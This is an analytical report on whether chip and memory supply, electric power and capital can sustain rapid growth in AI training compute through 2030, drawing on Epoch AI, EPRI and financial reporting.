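Buyers can reduce suppliers' risk by committing to purchases in advance. Micron has contracts for more than 75% of its fiscal 2027 deliveries, and Coherent, which makes optical components, has sold nearly all of its 2027 capacity. Some customers want memory so badly that they have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines. Such offers could lead SK Hynix to expand sooner, but they also move the risk to the buyers, who then need the money to keep their commitments.

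In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that people expected the HBM shortage to continue through 2027. *The Economist* estimated that it would last at least three more years. Micron's managers have declined to say when supply will catch up with demand. None of these is a precise forecast, but all are consistent with years of high prices before enough new capacity arrives.

Software could shorten the memory shortage by reducing how much memory AI models need. In March 2026 Google presented TurboQuant, an algorithm that does this, and the share prices of memory makers briefly fell. *The Economist* still expected demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to exceed supply. Developers who need less memory per user can serve more users with the same chips, so total demand may not fall.

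The most ambitious plan for new supply is Elon Musk's "Terafab", which he says will produce more processing power each year than today's entire semiconductor industry. Musk has enlisted the chipmaker Intel to help. But *The Economist* thinks Terafab is unlikely to start production before 2028, and that it would then operate at only a fraction of the planned scale, partly because Musk may not get enough advanced chipmaking machines. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, says that demand exceeds supply and forecasts revenue growth of more than 80% in 2027, though some of that could come from higher prices rather than more chips.

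### Whether there will be enough chips in 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that training compute would grow fourfold a year, and it also estimated whether manufacturers could make enough chips. The training run it projected for 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could get at most a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million.

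To estimate supply, Epoch AI projected that production of AI processor dies would grow by 30–100% a year, in line with packaging and HBM, and that advanced wafer production would grow by 5–20%. It assumed that about a fifth of those wafers would go to AI chips, then allowed for competition between developers and for the chips they would need to serve users. In the middle estimate, a single developer could devote about 100 million H100-equivalents to training, enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 4.5 times the size projected by the trend. The estimates ranged from 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, and at the low end the largest possible run was half the size projected by the trend.

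Production has grown near the top of that range. Recent growth in capacity seems to require doubling the number of dies each year, which is the highest rate Epoch AI considered. The world's stock was 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million before the end of 2027, about three years early.

The trend is also steeper now, with training compute growing fivefold a year instead of fourfold. Five years of such growth from Grok 4, which xAI released in mid-2025, would lead to a run of about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP in mid-2030, eight times the size Epoch AI planned for. If one developer had the same share of the world's chips and the run lasted the same time, the world would need about 800 million H100-equivalents, so the stock would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would supply enough chips, but twofold growth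 would supply only a little over half the number needed.

For compute to grow 2.3-fold a year, HBM output would have to grow nearly 1.9-fold a year, assuming memory per unit of compute keeps falling by a fifth annually. The 2024 forecasts had HBM output growing about 1.5-fold a year. In 2025 American chip designers could fill part of the gap with memory that had previously gone to China, but they have already used up that source. To keep chip supply on this path, memory makers would have to expand much faster than they had planned.

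## Electric power

Fivefold annual growth in training compute would require 800 million H100-equivalents by 2030, all of which would need electricity. Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over time. A data center that draws one gigawatt (GW) around the clock uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) in a year. American data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, which was 4.4% of the country's electricity. EPRI converts the 176 TWh to an average draw of about 20 GW.

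Power plants, lines and transformers must be large enough for peak power draw, while the fuel supply and the electricity bill depend on total energy use. Data centers rarely draw their full rated capacity. In 2024 experts told Epoch AI that data centers use 40–50% of it on average, and Dominion, the largest utility in Northern Virginia, put the figure at 60%. An average draw of 20 GW therefore implied 33 to 50 GW of capacity. Comparing a forecast of capacity with a record of consumption overestimates growth by about a factor of two.

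### What a data center draws

AI chips account for only about 40% of a data center's power. The other processors, networking equipment and fans around them roughly double the draw, and the building's cooling and power distribution add another 10–30%. Analysts call the power drawn by the computing equipment "IT power" and the total "facility power".

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW of power. It multiplied the number of chips of each type by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover the rest of the data center. Actual use was lower because some of the chips were not yet running and few run at full power all the time. Drawing 30 GW continuously would use about 263 TWh a year, compared with 205 TWh for all the world's data centers in 2018.

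Earlier estimates were much lower. In August 2025 EPRI put US AI capacity at 5 GW and assumed that the US had half of the world total, which implies about 10 GW worldwide. AI capacity can't have tripled in four months, so we shouldn't calculate a growth rate from these two figures.

The largest site in November 2026 was Anthropic and Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 followed with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The site figures are estimates, and about one in five is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order could be different.

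### Demand and supply grow at different rates

| What grew | Period | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of the largest site | since August 2024 | 3.3 |
| Power capacity of the largest site | since mid-2024 | 2.3 |
| Power for the largest training runs | 2018–2025 | 2.2 |
| Electricity used by US data centers | 2018–2023 | 1.18 |
| Total US electricity supply | recent decades | about 1 |

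The first two rows come from doubling times of seven months for computing capacity, in Epoch AI's data, and ten months for power. Dividing the annual growth factor for capacity by the one for power gives an efficiency gain of about 1.4-fold a year, the same as the gain in leading AI chips. The two gains match partly because Epoch AI sometimes calculates a site's power from its chips.

Growth in the power capacity of the largest sites may soon slow. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 GW in the second quarter of 2028. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would be around 3.6 GW by then. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because Epoch AI counts only sites already under construction. Developers have built working data centers on empty land in under two years, so a larger site could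 still open in time.

In mid-2026, AI still used only a few percent of US electricity, compared with 12% for air conditioning (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*).

### What the runs of 2030 would need

EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs will draw 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030, up from around 100 MW in early 2025. They randomly sampled thousands of combinations of growth rates for compute, efficiency and training time, and their central estimate was that power demand would grow 2.6-fold a year. At the top of the 2030 range, a single run would use more than 1% of US generating capacity.

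EPRI and Epoch AI forecast how much power developers will want. They did not model whether utilities could supply it, and they say it is unclear whether training runs of 10 GW will be feasible by 2030. They assumed that training compute would grow 4.2-fold a year. If it instead grew fivefold a year, power would rise about 3.1-fold a year, from the roughly 150 MW used to train Grok 4 to about 43 GW in mid-2030, far above the forecast range.

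Epoch AI considered it plausible that AI data centers would total more than 100 GW worldwide and more than 50 GW in the US by 2030. The worldwide figure now looks low, because going from 30 GW to 100 GW in five years takes growth of only 27% a year. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a projection by RAND, an American research institute, of up to 327 GW worldwide.

The chip figures support the higher number. At the end of 2025, 20 million H100-equivalents needed 30 GW. The 800 million needed in mid-2030 would take about 260 GW if efficiency improves by 40% a year, or nearly 400 GW if it improves by 28% a year.

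### How much power one developer could get

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how much power could be supplied to a single campus and to a network of sites. It expected 1 to 5 GW for one campus by 2030. A campus can buy power directly from a neighboring plant, but only 27 US plants were larger than 2.5 GW, and most of their output was probably already under contract. When Amazon tried to buy 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities objected that it was avoiding its share of grid costs. A campus can also draw on the local grid. Northern Virginia, the largest data center hub in the US, had nearly 300 data centers with a combined capacity of 5 GW, which might reach 10 GW by 2030. A 10 GW campus would therefore need as much power as all the region's data centers might need in 2030.

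A network of sites can draw on several regional grids. Epoch AI's central estimate went as follows:

1. US data center capacity grows 15% a year, from 40 GW to about 90 GW in 2030.
2. Uses other than AI grow 8% a year and take 60 GW, which leaves 30 GW for AI.
3. The largest company gets a third of that and uses 80% of its part for one training run.

The result is about 8 GW. Varying the assumptions gives a range of 2 to 45 GW, enough for training runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

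Epoch AI concluded that power would probably limit training before chips did. It estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size that would keep to the trend, needed 6 GW. At that ratio, 8 GW would support about 2.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, while its central estimate of chip supply was enough for 9 × 10²⁹. Fivefold growth implies 43 GW, which is close to the top of Epoch AI's range for power.

The AI part of this estimate was too cautious. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the US had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025. If the US had between half and three-quarters of the 30 GW at the end of 2025, it already had 15 to 22 GW, and one more doubling would reach the 30 GW expected for 2030 or beyond. Epoch AI had deliberately assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts were forecasting.

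### Training across several sites

The higher figures depend on training one model at several sites at once. Each site processes part of a batch of data, and then the sites exchange their proposed changes to the model's weights before starting the next batch. Distance limits how often they can do this. On an 11,000-kilometer fiber loop connecting the main US data centers, one exchange takes at least 0.11 seconds, which allows up to about 240 million exchanges in a 300-day run. Epoch AI calculated that, with batches of 60 million tokens, this would allow a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, hundreds of times larger than its 2030 projection.

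The capacity of the connection matters more than its delay. Sending the updates for a model with 16 trillion weights through a single modern switch would take about five seconds and limit the run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But developers can install many switches and more fiber, which cost little compared with the chips. Epoch AI expected connections to support runs of at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

Spreading a training run across several sites helps with local power shortages, but the total power the run needs stays the same. Google has already trained Gemini models in more than one metropolitan area. In 2025 Epoch AI worked out how a 10 GW run could be spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it expected developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first.

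### Why developers can pay for power

The main argument that power won't stop AI is that power costs little compared with chips. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) estimates that chips in the most advanced data centers cost about ten times as much as power. If the price of power tripled, the combined cost would rise by only 18%. Anyone willing to buy the chips should be willing to pay the increase, so Epoch AI expects power shortages to delay construction by months rather than years.

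Waiting for power is also expensive. An H100 that costs $30,000 and lasts five years loses $6,000 in value each year. Its electricity, including power for cooling and other equipment, costs about $1,500 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. An owner whose chips would otherwise sit idle for a year could therefore pay up to five times the usual price for temporary power. This explains why xAI rented gas generators before its grid connection was ready. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days.

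Power may not stay this cheap relative to chips. In 2024 Epoch AI calculated that building and operating gas plants to power a training run would cost about 20% as much as the chips. It expected this share to reach 40% by 2030, because computing per dollar spent on chips would grow eightfold while computing per unit of energy would grow only fourfold. In its more recent figures, these two measures improve at similar rates, so the share would change little.

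Epoch AI argues that America's electricity supply stayed flat probably because demand was flat, contrary to the usual view that builders couldn't expand it. Real electricity prices barely changed in two decades, and they should have risen if builders had been unable to meet demand. This is a good reason not to treat past growth as a limit, but it doesn't show how fast builders could respond now.

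Epoch AI lists several sources for the roughly 100 GW that US AI might need by 2030:

- **Gas.** GE Vernova plans to build 24 GW of turbines a year by 2028 and Siemens more than 30. Together they could deliver over 200 GW by 2030, though for customers of every kind around the world. Older forecasts had the US adding over 100 GW of gas capacity by then, of which about 80 GW would be reliably available at peak demand.
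- **Solar.** The US installed 40 GW in 2024. Five more years at that rate would add 200 GW, but since panels produce nothing at night, Epoch AI counts this as only about 40 GW of data center capacity. Batteries or gas backup could allow some sites to run without the grid.
- **Flexible use.** Utilities build for the few hours when demand peaks, so the grid has spare capacity the rest of the time. By one estimate, data centers that cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, in partial reductions spread over about 85 hours, could connect 76 GW without new power plants. Google has agreed to such arrangements in Indiana and Tennessee.

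Epoch AI warns that nobody has tried flexible use on anything like this scale. When PJM, the largest US grid operator, proposed a version that could become mandatory, data center companies objected to getting worse service than existing customers.

### What money can't speed up

A small cost share shows that developers will pay a high price for power, but not that anyone can deliver it soon. These are typical US waiting times from Epoch AI's two studies:

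| Equipment or step | Time |
|---|---|
| New transmission line | about 10 years |
| Grid connection for a new power plant | about 5 years |
| Large combined-cycle gas turbine | 3–4 years |
| Electrical transformer | up to 2 years |
| Small gas turbine | 1.5–2 years |

Only the last two are about as fast as building a data center. Small turbines can cost over 50% more than large ones, which AI developers can afford. But GE Vernova's orders already extend into 2028. A developer who pays extra to move up the queue takes a turbine another customer would have had, and total production doesn't rise until manufacturers expand.

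Several analysts think the shortage is mainly a delivery problem. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that America has enough electricity for its data centers but struggles to get it to them. In Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, Juan Arismendi-Zambrano of University College Dublin similarly blames local bottlenecks, which arise because large campuses grow faster than grids can be upgraded and permits issued. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* therefore treats "speed-to-power", or how quickly a site can get electricity for its chips, as the key measure.

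Some developers are avoiding the grid altogether. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counted more than 350 announced campuses of over 100 megawatts and found that the largest planned to generate their own power. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and data centers, describes the turbines, engines and fuel cells that make this possible, but says the grid has supported most of the buildout so far.

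On-site generation can itself provoke opposition. In Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, rose sharply near Colossus 1 after xAI installed gas turbines. Electricity bills are another source of conflict. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in early 2026 than a year before, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Some observers instead blame the grid operator's forecasts, since prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centers. Either way, voters who blame data centers for higher bills can press officials to refuse permits, and developers can't always solve that by paying more for electricity. The Carnegie Endowment lists political opposition, grid capacity and permitting among the constraints that are tightening in the US.

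Epoch AI predicted waits of months rather than years, and so far this has held up fairly well at the largest sites. Abilene grew from 0.3 GW in April 2026 to about 0.8 GW in November. But these sites belong to the richest buyers, who took the best locations first, so later projects may wait longer.

### Why connection queues overstate demand

Grid queues, often cited as evidence of both enormous demand and a hopeless shortage, should be interpreted with care. In Britain, for example, the total capacity of projects with contracts to draw power from the grid rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to the energy regulator Ofgem (2025). Nearly all of the increase came from projects connecting to the high-voltage transmission network, which rose from 17 to 97 GW.

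Data centers accounted for 73 GW of the new total. That is more than Great Britain's peak demand in 2025, which IET's *Data centres face hefty fees to secure connections to the UK electricity* reports was 45 GW. The data centers in the queue would need more than twice as much power as all the world's AI chips did at the end of that year.

Much of this demand isn't real. Britain has traditionally handled requests in order of arrival, and waits are long, so an early place is valuable even to a developer who has no customers or money yet. Developers can also apply in several places for the same project. A company that wants one 300-megawatt data center but reserves capacity for it at five sites adds 1,500 megawatts to the queue and will use at most 300. Chip suppliers similarly double-count demand when each plans to meet all of OpenAI's needs.

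Ofgem's *Summary of Call for Input Responses* (2026) also describes many of the queued projects as unlikely to progress, and the UK government's *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* attributes the queue's rapid growth to speculation. Ofgem's *Curate* (July 2026) proposes a commitment fee for data centers and milestones they would have to meet to keep their places. The fee would make it expensive to hold several places for one project, so the queue should shrink toward what developers intend to build.

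Speculative applications still delay viable projects, which have to wait behind them. Even if only a tenth of the 73 GW in the queue were built, it would equal about 16% of Britain's peak demand.

### How many doublings are left

If the world's computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and chips become 40% more efficient each year, AI's power use has to grow about 1.8-fold a year, doubling roughly every 14 months. The US started 2026 with perhaps 15 to 22 GW of AI capacity. The 100 GW that Epoch AI thinks the country can supply by 2030 would allow between two and three doublings. If AI received all the reliable new gas capacity, all the usable solar and the full 76 GW from flexible use, it would have about 200 GW, enough for one more doubling. With three to four doublings in total, growth could continue at this rate until between mid-2029 and late 2030. That assumes other users need none of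 the new supply, although factories, cars and heating are also switching to electricity.

After that, the total supply has to grow much faster. If everyone else's use stays constant,

> growth in total supply = AI's share × growth in AI's use

If AI uses 3% of electricity and its use grows 80% a year, total supply has to grow by 2.4% a year to meet that growth. The US last saw growth of 2–3% in about the 1980s, according to Epoch AI. After AI's use doubles three times, its share would be around 20%, and total supply would have to grow by about 16% a year.

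The US generated 477 GW on average in 2023, so 16% growth means adding more than 75 GW of average output in one year. During its gas boom of 2000 to 2010, the country added about 25 GW of gas capacity a year. GE Vernova and Siemens together plan to build around 54 GW of turbines for the whole world in 2028. To keep AI compute growing at its present rate beyond that point, manufacturers would have to make several times as much generating equipment, and utilities would have to build lines and substations just as quickly.

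## Capital

Capital pays for energy and chips, and it can grow much faster than either. A company can double its budget in a few months, whereas a memory chip maker needs years to double its output. But investors supply money only if they expect AI to earn it back, and those expectations can change in much less time than it takes to build a power plant.

### How fast spending has grown

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in all of 2026, up from about $250 billion in 2024, which would be growth of about 70% a year. According to FactSet (2026), a financial data company, most capital spending by the largest cloud companies goes to AI computing, data centers and related infrastructure.

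In January 2026 the four companies planned to spend about $640 billion, and most raised their plans during the year. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late delivering capacity, so at least in that case equipment was short rather than money.

So far, extrapolation has predicted this spending better than analysts have. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter. They spent $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Over roughly the same months, analysts raised their average forecast for 2026 from $485 billion to about $730 billion, according to The Next Web (2026).

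Forecasts for later years are further apart. Epoch AI's trend passes $1 trillion in 2027. Bank of America expects up to $1.16 trillion that year, according to the Italian news site LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The estimates FactSet collected rise from about $690 billion in fiscal 2026 to only about $900 billion in fiscal 2028, or 14% a year.

If price-performance improves by 30–40% a year, buying four times as much computing capacity each year requires spending to grow 2.9- to 3.1-fold (4 ÷ 1.4 and 4 ÷ 1.3). Starting from $730 billion in 2026, spending would exceed $2 trillion in 2027 and reach $6–7 trillion in 2028. If spending grows by 70% a year at the same rate of improvement, the capacity bought each year grows 2.2- to 2.4-fold. This is close to the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales since 2024, during which price-performance improved a little faster than 40%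 a year.

### Two forecasts that money would run out

Forecasters have predicted before that rising costs would soon end the growth of AI compute. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) started from OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Because the price of computing was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, a system that taught itself to play Go.

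Carey then estimated the most that anyone could spend on one experiment. He assumed a limit of $20 billion for a company, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and $200 billion for the US government, or 1% of GDP, the share it had once spent on the Manhattan Project. Companies would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6. Specialized chips that made computing another thousand times cheaper would add three or four years, so Carey concluded that the trend could last ten years at most. For it to continue much longer, economic output would have to grow tenfold or more every year.

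Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, made a similar calculation with a doubling time of 3.4 months. They priced training at Google's cloud rates and worked out when a model on the trend line would cost as much as some famous projects:

| Cost of the largest model | Date on the trend line |
|---|---|
| $3.5 billion (National Ignition Facility) | October 2022 |
| $13.25 billion (search for the Higgs boson) | May 2023 |
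| $450 billion (one year of the Apollo program, by their estimate) | October 2024 |
| US GDP | June 2026 |

Lohn and Musser found that cheaper computing barely changed the result. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost of the largest model would pass US GDP in May 2027. Chip supply would limit growth at about the same time. By the end of 2025, one model would need every AI processor in every data center for three years, and a tenfold error in their estimate of chip supply would delay this by only a year. They therefore expected the trend to break within two to three years, and suspected that it already had.

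Growth in AI compute slowed as predicted, but long before the money ran out. It had fallen to about fourfold a year around 2018, when the largest experiments cost millions of dollars. Even GPT-3, in 2020, probably cost less than $5 million to train. A likelier cause, as Epoch AI later suggested, is that researchers had used up their spare computing capacity.

Compute has fallen far below the old trend. Under Carey's projection, an experiment at the private ceiling would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP in 2022. Grok 4 used half as much three years later. Lohn and Musser's trend line reached nearly 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2021, and extending it to mid-2025 gives about 900 times the compute of Grok 4.

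Both forecasts were less accurate about what came next. Lohn and Musser expected progress to depend much more on better algorithms and hardware than on larger amounts of compute. Instead, training compute kept growing about fivefold a year, and budgets passed levels that had looked extreme. Amazon plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, eleven times Carey's ceiling for a company and more than his ceiling for the US government. That money will pay for far more than one experiment, so the ceiling may still hold, but research budgets from 2017 were a poor guide to what companies would spend once AI products earned revenue.

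The two papers therefore show that arithmetic can rule out one rate of exponential growth without ruling out slower ones. Costs that rise tenfold every year or so soon exceed any budget. Slower exponential growth followed, and by the same kind of calculation its costs would also exceed any budget, but later.

### When spending overtakes cash flow

Until recently the largest cloud companies could pay for data centers out of the cash their businesses generated. In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated when this would end for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Using the companies' quarterly filings from mid-2023 to early 2026, it fitted exponential trends to their operating cash flow (the cash a business generates before investment) and their capital expenditure (cash payments for property and equipment). Cash flow had grown about 23% a year and capital expenditure about 70%, so the two trends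 would cross around the third quarter of 2026.

The date varies by company. On these trends, Oracle was already spending more than it brought in and Amazon was reaching that point. Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. The combined date could fall anywhere between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, depending on the starting quarter used for the cash-flow trend.

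A company can spend more on capital than its operations bring in and still be profitable, because it pays for a data center at once but deducts the cost from profits over several years. This is why all five companies have remained profitable. According to The Next Web, Amazon's operating cash flow rose 30% to $148.5 billion in the year to March 2026, while the cash left after capital spending fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion.

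If both trends continued, capital spending would exceed cash flow by 38% one year after overtaking it, and the companies would need outside money for just over a quarter of their spending. After two years, the excess would be 91%, and they would need outside money for nearly half. Bank of America forecasts a smaller shortfall for 2027, about $163 billion, or 14% of spending of up to $1.16 trillion.

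The hyperscalers have already started raising outside capital for their AI buildout. Alphabet sold $85 billion of shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash*. LaC News24 reports that the five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of debt in 2027. Cash reserves can also fund part of the buildout for a time.

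### Borrowing against Anthropic's future revenue

AI developers have less cash than the cloud companies and much shorter track records. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing for this plan. Lenders had agreed to provide much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

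Most of the debt pays for chips. A company created only for this deal borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go to the lenders, who can have the equipment sold if the payments stop. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks of chips arrive, so the debt grows roughly in line with the equipment securing it.

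Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic defaults, reportedly up to $29 billion. The guarantee makes the loans cheaper. Lenders receive 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. Some of that difference is because the unguaranteed debt is repaid last, so the guarantee lowers the rate by at most 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on the $24 billion that pays 5.75%.

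Another $15.2 billion pays for data centers at five sites, with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. At each site, a project company borrows the money, builds the data center and rents it to Fluidstack, a cloud provider that supplies Anthropic. Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At one site, Lake Mariner, lenders still charge 7.75% interest, probably because construction could run late and Google's support is limited.

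Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. The Anthropic case supports this well, because investors agreed to lend more than five times the company's yearly revenue, which then rose to an annual rate of over $47 billion by May 2026.

The loan is weaker evidence about much larger plans. Broadcom supports all but 13% of the chip debt. Broadcom and two of the investment firms behind the loan, Apollo and Blackstone, hope to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028. On similar terms, that would require up to about $690 billion of debt for the chips, with about $600 billion of it guaranteed. The guarantor pays nothing as long as the developers pay. But if demand for AI collapsed, many of the guarantees could come due at once, and used AI chips would sell for very little.

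Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending on compute is still growing three- to fourfold a year, much faster than the cloud companies' capital spending. To sustain this growth, the two developers would need more money from other lenders or an ever larger share of world compute.

### Whether capital is the next bottleneck

Some of the industry's suppliers expect money to run short. Yong reported in *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital* that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, predicted this at a panel in Singapore in October 2026. He said Broadcom was overcoming its shortages of wafers and memory. According to *英特爾與博通執行長示警 融資恐成AI發展最大瓶頸*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, he thought the memory shortage might end within a year and the wafer shortage by 2028 or 2029. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, worried about the rising cost of capital and whether investors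 would get an adequate return.

The warning is compatible with Epoch AI's conclusion, which is about the near term. If memory, wafers and power all become easier to get, money becomes the remaining limit. Hock Tan also sees the problem from an unusual position, since his company guarantees Anthropic's debt. But a supplier has an interest in telling customers that its shortages will pass, and many analysts expect the memory shortage to last longer than he does.

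Higher interest rates make the problem worse because data center owners borrow years before they earn a full return, as the Swedish news site Realtid's *Vd:ar pekar ut en möjlig flaskhals i AI-boomen* points out. Broadcom's Hock Tan warned that demand could also weaken if more capable models disappoint or arrive more slowly, according to the German financial site wallstreet-online's *Intel und Broadcom schlagen Alarm*. Neither he nor Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, expected this soon, and Lip-Bu Tan saw no marked slowdown for two to three years.

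Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion, according to The Information. The investment needed by 2030 is nearly $7 trillion, according to the same article, based on a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of data center demand. Fivefold annual growth in training compute would require more investment, because it implies 800 million H100-equivalents in mid-2030, which would need roughly 260 to 400 gigawatts. At $50 billion per gigawatt, expanding to that range from the 30 gigawatts of 2025 would cost roughly $12 trillion to $18 trillion.

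If the four largest spenders kept increasing their capital expenditure by 70% a year, they would spend a little over $10 trillion between the start of 2026 and mid-2030. That is close to the lower figure, so the present growth in spending might nearly pay for the trend. However, the four companies would have to spend about $6 trillion in 2030 alone.

### How long spending can outgrow the economy

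AI capital expenditure is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. That is a little less than 1% of world output, which is more than $100 trillion. The table shows how long different rates of spending growth could continue if spending starts at 1% of output and price-performance improves by 35% a year.

| Annual growth factor of compute purchases | Annual growth factor of spending | Years to 10% of today's world output | Years to 100% |
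|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

If AI spending grew 70% a year, it would equal all of today's economic output in about nine years. Errors in the estimate of current spending change that date little. For example, if AI takes up only 0.5% of output today, the date would come 1.3 years later. If the economy grew at a normal rate of 3% a year, spending would equal output about six months later than if output stayed at today's level.

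The limit on AI spending is lower than total output, because people need to consume some of what is produced. Investment of all kinds, from houses to railways, makes up roughly a quarter of world output. If AI spending grew 70% a year, it would equal today's total investment after about six years, and by then it would have displaced a great deal of other investment.

Revenue probably sets an even lower limit on spending. If computing equipment loses 30% of its value each year and investors want a 10% return, the equipment has to earn about 40% of its current value every year, after running costs. If spending grows 70% a year, all the equipment in use is worth about 1.7 times the latest year's spending, so it has to earn about two-thirds of that spending. By the time spending reached 10% of world output, AI would have to earn nearly 7% of world output after running costs. Buildings and power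 equipment last longer than chips, so the true figure is somewhat lower, but earnings would still have to grow as fast as spending.

If budgets reached the ceiling and then grew only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, purchases of computing capacity would still grow 34–44% a year, doubling every 23 to 28 months. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI similarly expected a doubling time substantially longer than 20 months once budgets grew with the economy.

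### Whether AI could pay for its own growth

The ceiling assumes that AI doesn't change how fast the economy grows. If AI does much of the work that people do now, output could grow much faster and pay for more compute. *GATE*, an economic model from Epoch AI, represents this as a loop:

1. Society invests in chips and in research on hardware and algorithms, which raises effective compute.
2. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, and more copies of it can work on each task.
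3. The extra work raises output.
4. Part of the extra output goes into further investment in AI.

The second step determines how soon the loop speeds up. In *GATE*, automation stays at its initial level until effective compute, the model's measure of AI capability, passes a threshold. Each further tenfold increase then automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do all of them. If full automation takes 10,000 times the compute at the threshold, each tenfold increase automates a quarter of the tasks that were left at the threshold. Users set the gap between the threshold and full automation because nobody knows how large it is.

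Better algorithms help the loop more quickly than better chips because they improve all the compute already in use, while better chips improve only new purchases. Computing equipment loses about 30% of its capacity each year through failures and obsolescence, so a society that stopped investing would have about a third of its compute left after three years.

The model also makes rapid expansion expensive. If *x* is the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, each unit costs more than it would without bottlenecks by this factor:

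> cost multiplier = ((1 + *ax*)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ*ax*)

Here *a* sets the size of these adjustment costs, and χ sets how steeply they rise. *GATE* uses values of χ above 2, partly because a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. With *a* = 1 and χ = 3, chosen only for illustration, doubling the stock in a year costs 2.3 times the normal price per unit, and quadrupling it costs 7 times that price.

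Suppose society starts with one unit of compute and wants four. Adding three units in one year costs as much as 21 units at the normal price. Doubling the stock each year for two years costs only as much as 7, ignoring depreciation and cheaper hardware. An economy that could easily afford the chips might therefore still buy them slowly. The direction of this effect in the model is realistic, since AI chip prices have risen with demand while suppliers remain reluctant to expand, but its size depends on parameters that are hard to measure.

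*GATE* leaves out the problem that worries the heads of Broadcom and Intel, which is persuading lenders that the revenue will arrive. In its basic version, a single planner who knows the future chooses how much to invest based on the benefit to everyone's consumption. An optional version adds uncertainty about how much compute automation takes, which its developers expect to reduce investment. The model can therefore help show whether society could afford more compute, but not whether private investors would fund it.

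For the loop to work in time, AI has to raise total output, not just the AI industry's share of it. Anthropic's revenue grew more than fivefold in about five months, but its customers may have paid by spending less on staff or other software. Revenue diverted from other spending can finance growth for a while, but it eventually reaches a limit, as does a rising share of the world's compute.

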